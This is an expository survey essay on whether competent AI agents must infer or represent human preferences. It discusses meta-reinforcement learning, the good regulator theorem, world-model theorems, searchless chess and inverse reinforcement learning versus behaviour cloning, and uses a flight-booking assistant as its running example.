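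Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked inside trained networks to see whether they work as the theory says. They trained ten networks on each of 10 prediction tasks and 4 bandit tasks for which they could calculate the optimal answer. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Networks with different random starting weights followed different paths early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

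To compare how a trained network and an optimal agent work internally, the researchers gave both the same inputs and recorded their internal states. They trained a translator to convert one system's states into the other's and checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the network's states into the optimal agent's worked very well. The opposite direction was less reliable, and the network sometimes gave noticeably different outputs when given the translated states.

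Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because the networks retain more than they need. The optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network may be in two different states, and a translator can't tell from the predictor's state which one the network is in. This explanation is plausible, since nothing in training rewards a network for discarding irrelevant details. But it means the evidence for representation is weaker when a translated state is put into the network and the output observed, which is similar to an activation intervention, than when the network's state is translated out, which is similar to probing.

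The stronger result also calls for caution, because the translators were neural networks with three hidden layers and might have done some of the inference themselves. Mikulik and colleagues limited this by first compressing each network's state to the same number of dimensions as the optimal agent's. Even so, on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's about as well as those of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, in effect memorising the inputs, so the translator can recover whatever it needs. On these tasks, matching states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

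### Does a separate estimate help?

A network can infer the task implicitly, but *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) found that adding a component for this purpose usually helped. The agent had a belief network, which predicted the task from the history, and a policy, which used the belief network's internal features to choose actions. During training, the researchers gave the belief network the right answers, such as the location of a hidden target. The comparison agents, which were similar to RL², learned from reward alone. After training, no agent had access to the answers.

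In each of four simulated control problems, agents whose belief network trained on task descriptions outperformed all the agents that trained without the descriptions. In one problem, a robot had to find a hidden spot using noisy rewards. In another, a simulated cheetah had to run at a particular speed without being told what it was. The main exception was a simpler search problem, where one training algorithm could not reuse old data and the belief network learned too slowly to be useful.

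The agents with a belief network had both a separate component and extra information, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Another agent received the same answers through an additional output attached to its policy and value networks, so the information shaped its memory without having its own component. This agent did worse than the one with the separate network, including on the hardest problem, in which an agent controlling a rolling ball had to discover a secret sequence of tiles. Separation therefore seems to have helped in itself, perhaps because the belief network did not have to serve two objectives at once. These results do not contradict the derivation, which concerns what a network does once training has fully succeeded, but they suggest that an explicit component can make success easier to reach.

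The separate network also let the researchers watch the agent's estimate change. In the tile problem, they plotted the probability it gave each tile at each place in the sequence, and saw it rule out tiles that did not touch the ones already found. But the policy received the layer before these probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, because that layer held more information. An explicit component can therefore give people a readable summary while the rest of the system uses something harder to read.

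The harder problem in applying this to people is knowing the right answers. Humplik and colleagues knew them because they had designed the tasks, but nobody has a list of real travellers' true tastes. Weaker labels also helped, though, including an arbitrary index number for each training task. A booking company's customer numbers are equivalent, and predicting which past customer a new one resembles might work in place of predicting her θ.

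### Learning a partner's goal by working with her

Another drawback of RL² as a model of assistance is that it receives rewards even after training ends. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* that most meta-reinforcement learning methods need a new task's reward function to adapt to it, and that a non-expert user can't realistically score a robot's every step.

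Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant that has no component for storing preferences. Two agents, a principal and an assistant, move around a small grid to collect all the objects of one class, such as lemons but not plums. Only the principal is given the class. Both agents train on a shared reward, but the assistant does not observe that reward while it acts, and the two cannot exchange messages, so the assistant can infer the goal only from the principal's actions.

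The principal and assistant together earned an average of 4.6, against 4.0 for the principal alone. The benefit was much larger in a version that penalized each move by the principal, where the pair earned 3.6 and the principal alone 1.2. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would have raised the pair's totals to 4.9 and 4.0, so the trained assistant lost little by having to infer it. An assistant with a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, gave no significant benefit in the version without a penalty. When Woodward and colleagues replaced the trained principal with human users, the users also scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

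This is the closest of these experiments to the flight assistant. Its assistant has no reward model and no component that stores the goal, but its behaviour depends on the goal because it depends on a partner who knows the goal. By contrast, AssistanceZero, a later assistant for building in Minecraft, explicitly predicts what its partner wants.

However, part of what the assistant learns is a private convention with its training partner. In a related experiment, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), the partner learned to stand still if the first object to appear was bad, and the helper learned to infer from this that the other class was good. Together they earned an average of 9.29 out of a possible 10, compared with 5.99 for the partner alone. But a person might stand still because she is thinking or has been interrupted, and the helper would then pursue the wrong objects. As in inverse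 reinforcement learning, the inference relies on an assumption about how wants lead to actions, but the assumption is harder to check here because nobody wrote it down.

### Learning to infer a reward function

Training across many tasks can also produce a system with an explicit reward function. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the problem that a few demonstrations are usually compatible with a huge number of reward functions, especially when the function is a large neural network that takes images as input. Demonstrations of related tasks can narrow the choice. For example, a household robot may have different destinations on different days, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people.

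The method searches for good initial parameters ψ for the reward network. Given a few demonstrations of a new task, it adapts them by one or more steps of the form

ψ_new = ψ − α ∇L(ψ),

where L measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Training adjusts ψ so that, after this short adaptation, the reward function also explains other demonstrations of the same task. For the flight assistant, ψ would describe a typical traveller from whom it takes only a few bookings to reach any particular one. In the recurrent network, the corresponding prior is spread through weights that also choose the actions. Here it belongs to a reward function, and builders can examine what that function scores highly before any planner acts on it.

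A system can also adapt using comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on comparisons from 10 robot tasks, then adapted it to new tasks, such as closing a window. Their method generally performed as well as an earlier one while using a twentieth of the comparisons. In this test, a program supplied the answers from the true reward function. They adapted the reward model because they expected that adapting the policy directly would take more queries, since reinforcement learning is harder than fitting a model to labelled answers. That is a sensible practical argument for an explicit component, but this test did not compare the two approaches directly.

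The system that Ren and colleagues built is hard to classify as explicit or implicit. Its policy takes an extra input z, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. To adapt to a new user, the system draws a pool of candidate values for z, shows her pairs of behaviours, and keeps the candidate that conflicts least often with her answers. It tolerates some conflict because people make mistakes. The system is explicit by design, since it has a component for the estimate. But the builders left it to learn what the numbers in z mean, so someone inspecting it would know where to find the estimate but might not be able to interpret it.

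### From recurrent memory to in-context learning

Large language models also adapt while their weights stay fixed. They often perform a task better when the prompt contains a few examples of it, which is called in-context learning. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when the prompt contains a record of actions and rewards. This is essentially RL² with the prompt in place of a recurrent memory.

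The derivation extends easily to language models, which train with log loss on text by an enormous number of people. Here h can stand for the text so far and θ for whatever distinguishes one writer or situation from another. The lowest-loss predictor would again average over θ according to its posterior. Nobody has to organise the text into separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a learner with limited memory predicts one long stream of data. Its memory must eventually return to an earlier state, and the stretches between these returns serve as separate tasks. They add that the builders can't easily control what the system learns to infer this way, which they regard as an open safety problem.

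Whether a real language model carries out Bayesian inference is a different matter, because the derivation only describes an ideal one. It does give some checks that require no access to the model's insides. For our travellers, the order of past choices should not matter. The current prediction should also equal the average of the next two possible predictions, weighted by how likely each is:

0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.278 = 0.55.

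If a model's predictions drift up or down on average, whatever the traveller does, the model is not applying Bayes' rule to people of this kind. A model that passes this check may still be wrong about the population, because it can update consistently from badly mistaken assumptions. Researchers have tested language models on flight choices much like these.

Unlike RL², a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at everything in its prompt, so it has less need to compress the history into a running summary. It could work out the relevant part of a traveller's tastes afresh for each prediction. The argument that memory must act as a sufficient statistic is therefore less useful for locating an estimate of those tastes in a transformer, or for judging whether a single estimate exists.

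### Travellers from outside the training population

These guarantees apply to the population the system trained on. The posterior p(θ | h) combines the traveller's history with how common each θ was in training, so a θ that never occurred in training gets zero probability, whatever she does.

Suppose a new traveller doesn't care about price or time and takes the cheap flight exactly half the time. Our optimal predictor allows for only two types of traveller. After ten cheap choices and ten quick ones, it is 99.7 per cent confident that she is impatient and predicts that she will take the cheap flight with probability 0.20. More evidence makes it more confident but no more accurate. It applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the population it assumes includes no one like her.

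A real network may not give this answer. Histories with ten of each choice are rare among thrifty and impatient travellers, so training has done little to shape how the network responds to them. Ortega and colleagues note that behaviour in situations absent from training depends on how the network happens to generalise, especially for sequences longer than those it trained on. One network that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps still worked at 30. But in the tile problem, the agents that Humplik and colleagues trained on about 600 sequences did not fully generalise to the remaining ones, even though these followed the same rules. Explicit methods have the same problem, since Xu and colleagues also assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

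*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) identifies a related weakness. Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", with no special response to situations they know too little about. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to ambiguity, so that they act differently in such situations, and reports that these changes worked in simple decision experiments. A flight assistant trained this way might ask the indifferent traveller what she wants, while the ordinary one would keep booking her the quick flight.

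## Does acting well across a domain force a system to represent preferences?

How much a system must learn from the evidence about people's tastes depends on how well it must perform and how varied its tasks are. A simple calculation using the example of the thrifty and impatient travellers shows this.

### What good service requires

In the flight example, thrifty travellers score the cheap flight 10 and the quick one 8, while impatient travellers score them 0 and 10. An assistant that always books the quick flight therefore averages at least 8 with each group. If 8 is good enough, the assistant can ignore every history it receives and still be competent, so Shah's claim that competent systems must infer preferences fails here.

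Now suppose the assistant must average at least 9.5 with each group. If it books the cheap flight with probability p for thrifty travellers and q for impatient ones, its averages are 8 + 2p and 10 − 10q. So p must be at least 0.75 and q at most 0.05.

One past choice is too little evidence to separate the groups this well. Impatient travellers take the cheap flight a fifth of the time, so any rule based on one choice that keeps q at or below 0.05 also keeps p at or below 0.225. Two past choices are enough if the assistant books the cheap flight only for people who took it both times. Then p is 0.81, q is 0.04, and the averages are 9.62 and 9.60.

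So an assistant that meets the higher standard must use the history to separate the two groups, which is claim (a) in its weak sense. But the rule that does this fits on one line of code and contains no θ. A network with an explicit internal estimate of each traveller's tastes could also meet the standard, and the argument supports neither design over the other.

The argument also covers only distinctions that change a booking. One traveller may want the cheapest flight because she is short of money, and another because she enjoys a bargain. A flight assistant can treat them identically unless somebody else is paying, when their choices may differ. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about models of the environment, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose.

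More varied tasks require finer distinctions. Suppose an hour is worth θ pounds to a traveller, and a quick flight saves her four hours but costs c pounds more than a slow one. She is better off with the quick flight when 4θ is greater than c. Suppose also that the assistant has studied her history and never leaves her more than £5 worse off than the other flight would, whatever the fares. As c rises, the assistant must book the quick flight while c is more than £5 below 4θ, and the slow one once c is more than £5 above it. Anyone who finds the point where it switches can therefore work out θ to within £1.25 an hour.

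An assistant this reliable has her value of time in its policy, in the sense that we can infer that value from its bookings, even if no part of the assistant stores the number. If the airline offered only one price gap, we could infer only whether she values an hour at more or less than one particular amount.

### Utility functions that an observer can write down

The representation theorems of decision theory seem to support a stronger conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle. It also assumes that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change their order. If these assumptions hold, there is a function u such that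 the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value of u.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain that Leonard Savage's theorem fits both a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's behaviour, rather than starting from known probabilities. Maximising expected utility under those beliefs would produce the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues object that this shows nothing about what the agent has learned. We might be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to a policy that acts at random, which requires no understanding of the world.

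Shah made a related objection to inferring goals from these theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. For any policy, we can define a utility function that awards 1 whenever an action matches what the policy would do after that history and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this function perfectly. For example, an assistant that always books the first search result maximises a function that rewards booking the first result. We have no reason to look for that function inside the assistant, because we derived it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

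The trick works because the function can score whole histories, including the assistant's own actions. If it can score only the traveller's final flight and her remaining money, it can no longer fit every behaviour. Suppose an assistant pays £5 to swap flight A for B, another £5 to swap B for C, and another £5 to swap C for A. It has spent £15 to end up with flight A again, and no such function that values money could justify all three swaps. But the theorems concern the assistant's own choices, and it might pursue commission from airlines with perfect consistency while learning nothing about the traveller.

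The *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but contends that a system worth modelling as a utility maximiser will behave as if it had goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence considerations can make such behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Resolving this dispute would help predict how advanced AI will behave, but it would not tell us whether an AI that behaves consistently stores a utility function.

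### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that success at a task requires a model of the thing being controlled. In their set-up, events S in a system and responses R by a regulator jointly determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S might be changes in the weather, R the heating setting and Z the temperature of the room. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes,

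H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem concludes that the simplest regulator to reach the minimum has one fixed response to each event in S, so that R = h(S) for some function h.

The proof is short. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds differently to the same event, and that these responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, but an optimal regulator has already minimized it. So all the regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest.

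Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of what happens in the system. This is a very weak sense of "model" because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the function could be constant, with the regulator doing the same thing in every state. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a flight assistant that made its user miss every plane would produce perfectly predictable outcomes. And the set-up lets the regulator's response depend freely on S, whereas the flight assistant has to infer the traveller's tastes from indirect evidence.

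Conant and Ashby concluded that successful regulation implies a model sufficiently similar to the system being regulated, which someone may have built explicitly or which may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Their conclusion closely resembles Shah's claim that competent systems infer preferences, "though perhaps implicitly", but their proof does not establish it in a sense strong enough to support his claim. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who said their paper had possibly "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

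In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth adds a condition, an information bottleneck, under which an optimal minimal regulator must build an internal model. Suppose the flight assistant has to read forty past bookings, write a short note and delete the bookings before it learns whether the traveller will ask for a flight, a hotel or a change of dates. The note has to include whatever could matter to any of those requests, and if space is short it can't include much else. Among the regulator results, this gives the best reason to expect an estimate of the traveller's tastes in one identifiable place. But a transformer that has all forty bookings in its prompt doesn't face this bottleneck.

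Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original theorem does not generalise easily. Their replacement theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully, so it is closer to the representation theorems than to a discovery about the agent's internal parts.

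### Agents that must know how their world works

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent might behave intelligently without learning an explicit representation of it. Richens and colleagues set out to test whether such a shortcut to general ability exists. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can observe the current state fully and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

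- The agent's policy takes a history and a stated goal and returns an action, without randomness.

- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

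Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem concludes that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a tight flight connection works 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the error bound is about 0.19 for goals of depth 11 and 0.019 for goals of depth 1,001. So agents that can achieve longer goals must contain more accurate information about their environment. The relative error can still be large when P is tiny, so an agent may know very little about rare events.

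The proof finds a switching point, much as we did by raising the fare. Suppose an agent will attempt the tight connection ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: at most r successes, or more than r. If r is 7, the agent should choose more than seven successes, which has a 68 per cent chance. If r is 8, it should choose at most eight, which has a 62 per cent chance. A flawless agent therefore switches goals when r goes from 7 to 8, and we can infer from the switch that the true probability of making the connection is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range.

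Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not cover every competent system. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only pursues goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, even an optimal policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They add that their main result shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model for planning or any other particular purpose. In terms of our five tests, the result doesn't show that a simple probe could decode the model or that the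 model is causally used. Recovering the model took many questions and some calculation, which on Kirsh's view counts against calling it explicit.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns changes in the environment instead of new goals. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose high fares and crowded planes go together on some route. An agent can use that pattern to plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it may need to know this if the airline changes its prices.

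Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires δ to be below one half, because exactly one of the two goals in each test will come true and an agent that chose by tossing a coin would succeed half the time without knowing anything. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

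### Why these proofs stop short of what people want

The agents in both papers are given their goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method finds a world model from a policy and a goal. The flight assistant, however, has to get the goal from the traveller's history, so a theorem that takes the goal as an input cannot show that the assistant must infer it.

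One could try to get around this by giving the assistant the same goal for everyone, "leave this traveller satisfied", and treating her tastes as part of the environment. If the theorem applied, it would show that the policy encodes how likely each booking is to satisfy her, which would be very close to θ.

But the traveller's tastes are hidden, which violates the 2025 theorem's assumption of full observation. Cifuentes relaxes that assumption but still assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and no sequence of bookings reliably turns a thrifty traveller into an impatient one. We could restore this second assumption by treating one traveller with fixed tastes as the whole environment. The theorem would then cover an assistant tailored to her, but it would not show how an assistant must identify a stranger's tastes from their history.

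Predicting her reactions is also different from knowing what she wants. An assistant might predict exactly when she will complain without knowing whether she complains because she is unhappy or because complaining gets her vouchers. Whether any amount of behaviour could settle such questions is a separate problem.

The fare example directly establishes something about preferences, but only by assuming that the assistant performs very well at every fare and that she wants nothing except money and time. If she wanted more things, an observer would need more kinds of choice to tell those wants apart, and the assistant would have to handle every kind well.

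### The argument from simplicity

Even if no theorem requires a system to represent preferences, doing so may be the easiest way to act on them. Suppose a quick flight costs £1 to £200 more than a slow one, in whole pounds, and saves up to ten hours, in half-hour steps. A table of the right booking for one traveller in each case would have 4,000 entries. The rule "take the quick flight if it costs less than £30 for each hour saved" needs only one number. Anyone who learned that number from a few bookings could fill in the whole table, whereas someone who memorised entries one at a time would need to see nearly all of them.

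The same reasoning applies on a larger scale. A goal and a model of the world often give the shortest description of a complicated policy, so a learner that favours short descriptions should tend to find them. The problem with the utility function for the assistant that books the first result is that it is no shorter than the policy itself.

I think this is the best argument for expecting competent systems to develop something like an estimate of preferences, but it shows only a tendency. Training may not find the shortest description. A system with a goal and a world model also has to search for an action, so a policy that takes longer to describe but answers immediately may be better when time is short. And some travellers have no simple θ. If someone takes the quick flight on Mondays, the cheap one when her sister is travelling and whatever she took last time otherwise, the shortest description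 of her choices may be a list of habits.

### Christiano's case for learning policies

Paul Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on the website Arbital, addresses this argument. Christiano had proposed training agents to make the decisions their overseers would most approve of, rather than to pursue the outcomes people most want, and in the essay he considers three objections.

The simplicity argument holds that if a policy is easiest to represent as a goal plus a world model, then learning the goal should take less data and computation than learning the policy directly. Christiano replies with a thought experiment in which you have to earn the approval of an alien overseer. You could watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what they value, and help them get it. You might begin with another strategy and later find a better one, but in the long run you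 should earn at least about as much approval as this one would bring. An agent trained for approval can do the same, especially if its builders give it a hint in the form of a good algorithm for inferring goals.

Another objection is that there is plenty of data about the world and human goals, but feedback on individual decisions is hard to get. Christiano answers that an approval-seeking agent can learn from that data too. It needs only enough feedback to confirm a few hypotheses, for example that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes and takes such actions herself. It can then infer what "desired outcomes" means mostly by observing people. A flight assistant might need only a handful of ratings to learn that travellers approve of getting what they want, and could learn what they want from millions of unrated bookings.

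The remaining objection is that approval can't produce decisions better than the overseer's own judgement. Christiano proposes that the overseer judge actions with the help of another approval-directed agent, so that the two together are clever enough to evaluate what the trained agent does. Another way to exceed human ability is to use inverse reinforcement learning to separate the rational part of human decisions from the mistakes, then improve on the rational part. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it remains to be seen whether it can work.

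Christiano gives two reasons not to build an agent to infer goals from the start, even if it may end up doing so anyway. An approval-directed agent treats the inferred utility function as an approximation and can depart from it when it predicts that people would object. It can also improve its method of inference as it learns more about people. For example, if a flight assistant's estimate of θ favours a 4 a.m. departure to save £3, the assistant might recognise that travellers would object to that booking.

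His reply is persuasive about what an ideal learner could do, but weaker as a prediction about training, because an agent that could in principle discover a good way of inferring goals may never do so. The recurrent network had this problem when it failed to find a near-optimal bandit strategy by reinforcement learning, even though it could copy one. People can also approve of something they don't prefer. A traveller may approve of an itinerary because it looks cheap, then discover the baggage fee at the airport. Training an assistant on the approval she gave at booking would reward it for learning what looks cheap to her.

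However, Christiano's argument supports Shah's position on representation quite well. It gives a reason why a policy learner would infer what people want, and it doesn't require the builders to design a component for that purpose.

### Strong chess without search

Chess offers an early test of how much goal and search machinery a strong player needs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate the positions. This gave them about 530 million positions, each labelled with a value and a best move, and 15 billion value labels for individual legal moves. The labelling would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

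Researchers trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the value of each chess move. The resulting system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no explicit search through future positions at test time.

So strong play does not require explicit search while playing. This network does not show that strong play is possible without explicit values, though, because it outputs a value for each move. Behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the engine's chosen moves, is a better test of that. Ruoss and colleagues included both cloning and the prediction of whole positions' values in their comparisons. However, each position supplies only one best move but a value for every legal move, so the same games provide about 28 times as many labels for learning move values as for cloning. A difference in strength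 could therefore come from the amount of data.

What these networks can show is also limited because their labels come from Stockfish, which uses both search and explicit evaluation. Even a clone with no value output learns from an engine that evaluates positions explicitly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts its own work with that of Ruoss and colleagues, which it describes as distilling a search algorithm rather than optimising for playing strength.

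*Stop Regressing* (2024) later improved how the networks learn values. It used the same set-up but spread the training target over neighbouring values instead of assigning each move's value to a single category. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the original 270-million-parameter network had beaten a version of AlphaZero without search. With the new target, the network closed the gap to a much stronger version that ran 400 search simulations. Better value learning made up for a good deal of search, at least on puzzles. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) continues the research on searchless chess by looking for ways to go beyond copying a search engine.

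A network without explicit search might still look ahead internally, and a clone might still compute something like a value. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* cites studies of lookahead in an earlier version of its networks and of how AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge during training. Probes and interventions could show whether a clone computes such values, but not whether it could infer a person's tastes, because the goal of chess is the same for everyone.

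## When a machine learns from watching people, does inferring their goal beat copying them?

The searchless chess networks learned from an engine whose goal was known. When a machine learns from people's behaviour, their goals are uncertain, so its builders have to decide whether it should infer those goals or simply copy the behaviour.

### Why a goal might be worth inferring

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function defines a task more succinctly, robustly and transferably than a policy does. They treated this as a reason to recover reward functions from behaviour, but did not claim to have proved it.

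The flight assistant illustrates the point about transfer. Suppose a traveller always takes the 9.10 via Frankfurt, and the airline then drops the Frankfurt connection. A clone that has learned "take the 9.10 via Frankfurt" can no longer follow that rule, but a reward function over price and hours of travel still ranks the remaining flights.

Economists rely on the same idea. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that what structural econometricians call dynamic discrete choice and what machine learning researchers call entropy-regularised IRL are the same probabilistic model. In this model, people choose better options more often but not always, so two nearly equal flights get nearly equal shares of the bookings. Economists fit such models largely to predict choices under conditions that their data don't include, such as a new fare or a new tax.

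Another argument for inferring goals is that a clone's mistakes can multiply. Suppose that rearranging a disrupted journey takes 20 decisions, and that a clone errs in 1 per cent of the situations its records cover. If its mistakes always left it in situations the records cover, it would average 0.2 mistakes per journey. But the records come from someone who rarely errs, so a single mistake can put the clone in a situation that no record covers, such as when the traveller is in Zurich at midnight and the luggage is in Frankfurt. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining decision wrong, which raises the average to about 2 mistakes per journey, or about 7 if the journey takes 40 decisions. More generally, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that a predictor with error rate ε can accumulate errors on the order of εT² over T steps.

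A system with a reward function can recover from its mistake, because the reward function ranks the options in Zurich too. But the system also needs to know where each option leads, either from a model of the environment or from practice in it. A clone gets neither the model nor the practice, so when IRL beats cloning, the inferred goal may not be the only reason.

### When copying is enough

The εT² bound treats the error rate as fixed, so it can overstate how badly cloning does on long tasks. A journey with twice as many decisions gives the clone twice as many examples to learn from. If the clone uses the same weights for every decision, the extra examples roughly halve its error rate, and the chance of making at least one error during the journey stays about the same.

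Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, made this precise for clones that train with log loss. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's shortfall is at most proportional to

R × log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most that a whole journey can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that the clone can choose between. The length of the journey does not appear. Foster and colleagues also showed that letting the learner practise and ask the expert for corrections can't improve on this in general without further assumptions.

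This result favors cloning, but it assumes that one of the available policies is the expert's own. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) studies learners for which no available policy matches the expert, so even the best copy has some error. It shows that training a system to predict the next step can multiply that error by a factor that grows with the length of the task.

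The assumption also fails when the expert knows something that the records leave out. Suppose a human travel agent knows which of her clients are thrifty and books accordingly. In her records, each client's next booking is always the same kind as the last, so a clone learns to repeat whatever it booked before. When it works alone, it guesses the first booking for a new client, then keeps repeating that guess even if the client complains. More records wouldn't fix this, because they would show the same pattern.

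Practice would fix this. If the clone made its own bookings and the agent told it each time what she would have booked, it would learn that its own earlier guesses are not evidence and that complaints are informative. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports that when the context is hidden, learners that practise do much better than learners that only study records. It suggests that this helps explain why cloning has often performed poorly even with large datasets and powerful models. Cloning can match the expert on standard benchmarks because they have no hidden context.

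An expert may know a person's tastes even when the record omits them. But the remedy is practice with feedback, which a system can get without a component that represents θ.

### An expert whom the learner can only half copy

The commenter who defended IRL under Shah's post was thinking of a different failure, in which a clone keeps attempting the three-ticket trips it can't reproduce while an IRL system sticks to direct flights. Some arithmetic shows why more data would not help the clone and where the IRL system's advantage comes from.

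Suppose the traveller takes each kind of trip half the time. On any given day there are fifty combinations of tickets, only one of which connects properly. The traveller can spot it and the clone can't. The clone gives probability w to the direct flight and has to spread the rest evenly over the fifty combinations. Its average log loss is

−[0.5 log w + 0.5 log((1 − w)/50)].

The fifty only adds a constant to the loss, so the loss is still lowest at w = 0.5, just as it would be if the clone could find the right combination. The clone therefore attempts a three-ticket trip half the time, fails on 49 of every 50 attempts, and strands the traveller on 49 per cent of her journeys. Another million records would not change that figure, because the clone lacks the capacity to find the right combination.

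Suppose an IRL system observes that the traveller takes both kinds of trip, and infers that either is worth 10 to her if it works and that being stranded is worth 0. A direct flight is then worth 10 and an attempt at the three-ticket trip is worth 0.2 on average, so the system always books the direct flight.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the system choosing the best action that it can carry out. An IRL system that sampled its actions from its noisy model of the traveller would split its bookings as the clone does. A clone could avoid the problem by always taking the most likely complete itinerary, because the direct flight has a probability of 50 per cent and each combination only 1 per cent. But this fix fails if the clone first chooses between a direct flight and a multi-ticket trip, and the traveller takes the multi-ticket trip 60 per cent of the time. The clone will then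 attempt a multi-ticket trip every time and strand her on 98 per cent of her journeys.

The IRL system also happens to have the direct flight to fall back on. If the traveller only ever took three-ticket trips, the system could infer what she liked but couldn't provide it, and it would have no record of what she would accept instead. Shah's summary of an essay by Christiano, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, attributes this weakness to both methods, because a learner that can't do what the person does ends up in situations outside its training and may behave strangely. The argument made Shah doubt that either method could reliably capture the right behaviour.

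Much of IRL's advantage disappears when the learner can do everything the traveller can and has unlimited data. Most IRL methods allow for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so with enough data they tend towards the action that the person most often takes in each situation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues state in *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference* that a learner that models people as noisily rational therefore can't exceed human performance, because it doesn't model how they went wrong. For example, if the traveller never checks fares from the nearby airport, the learner will infer that she dislikes that airport.

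### GAIL: practising without a lasting reward function

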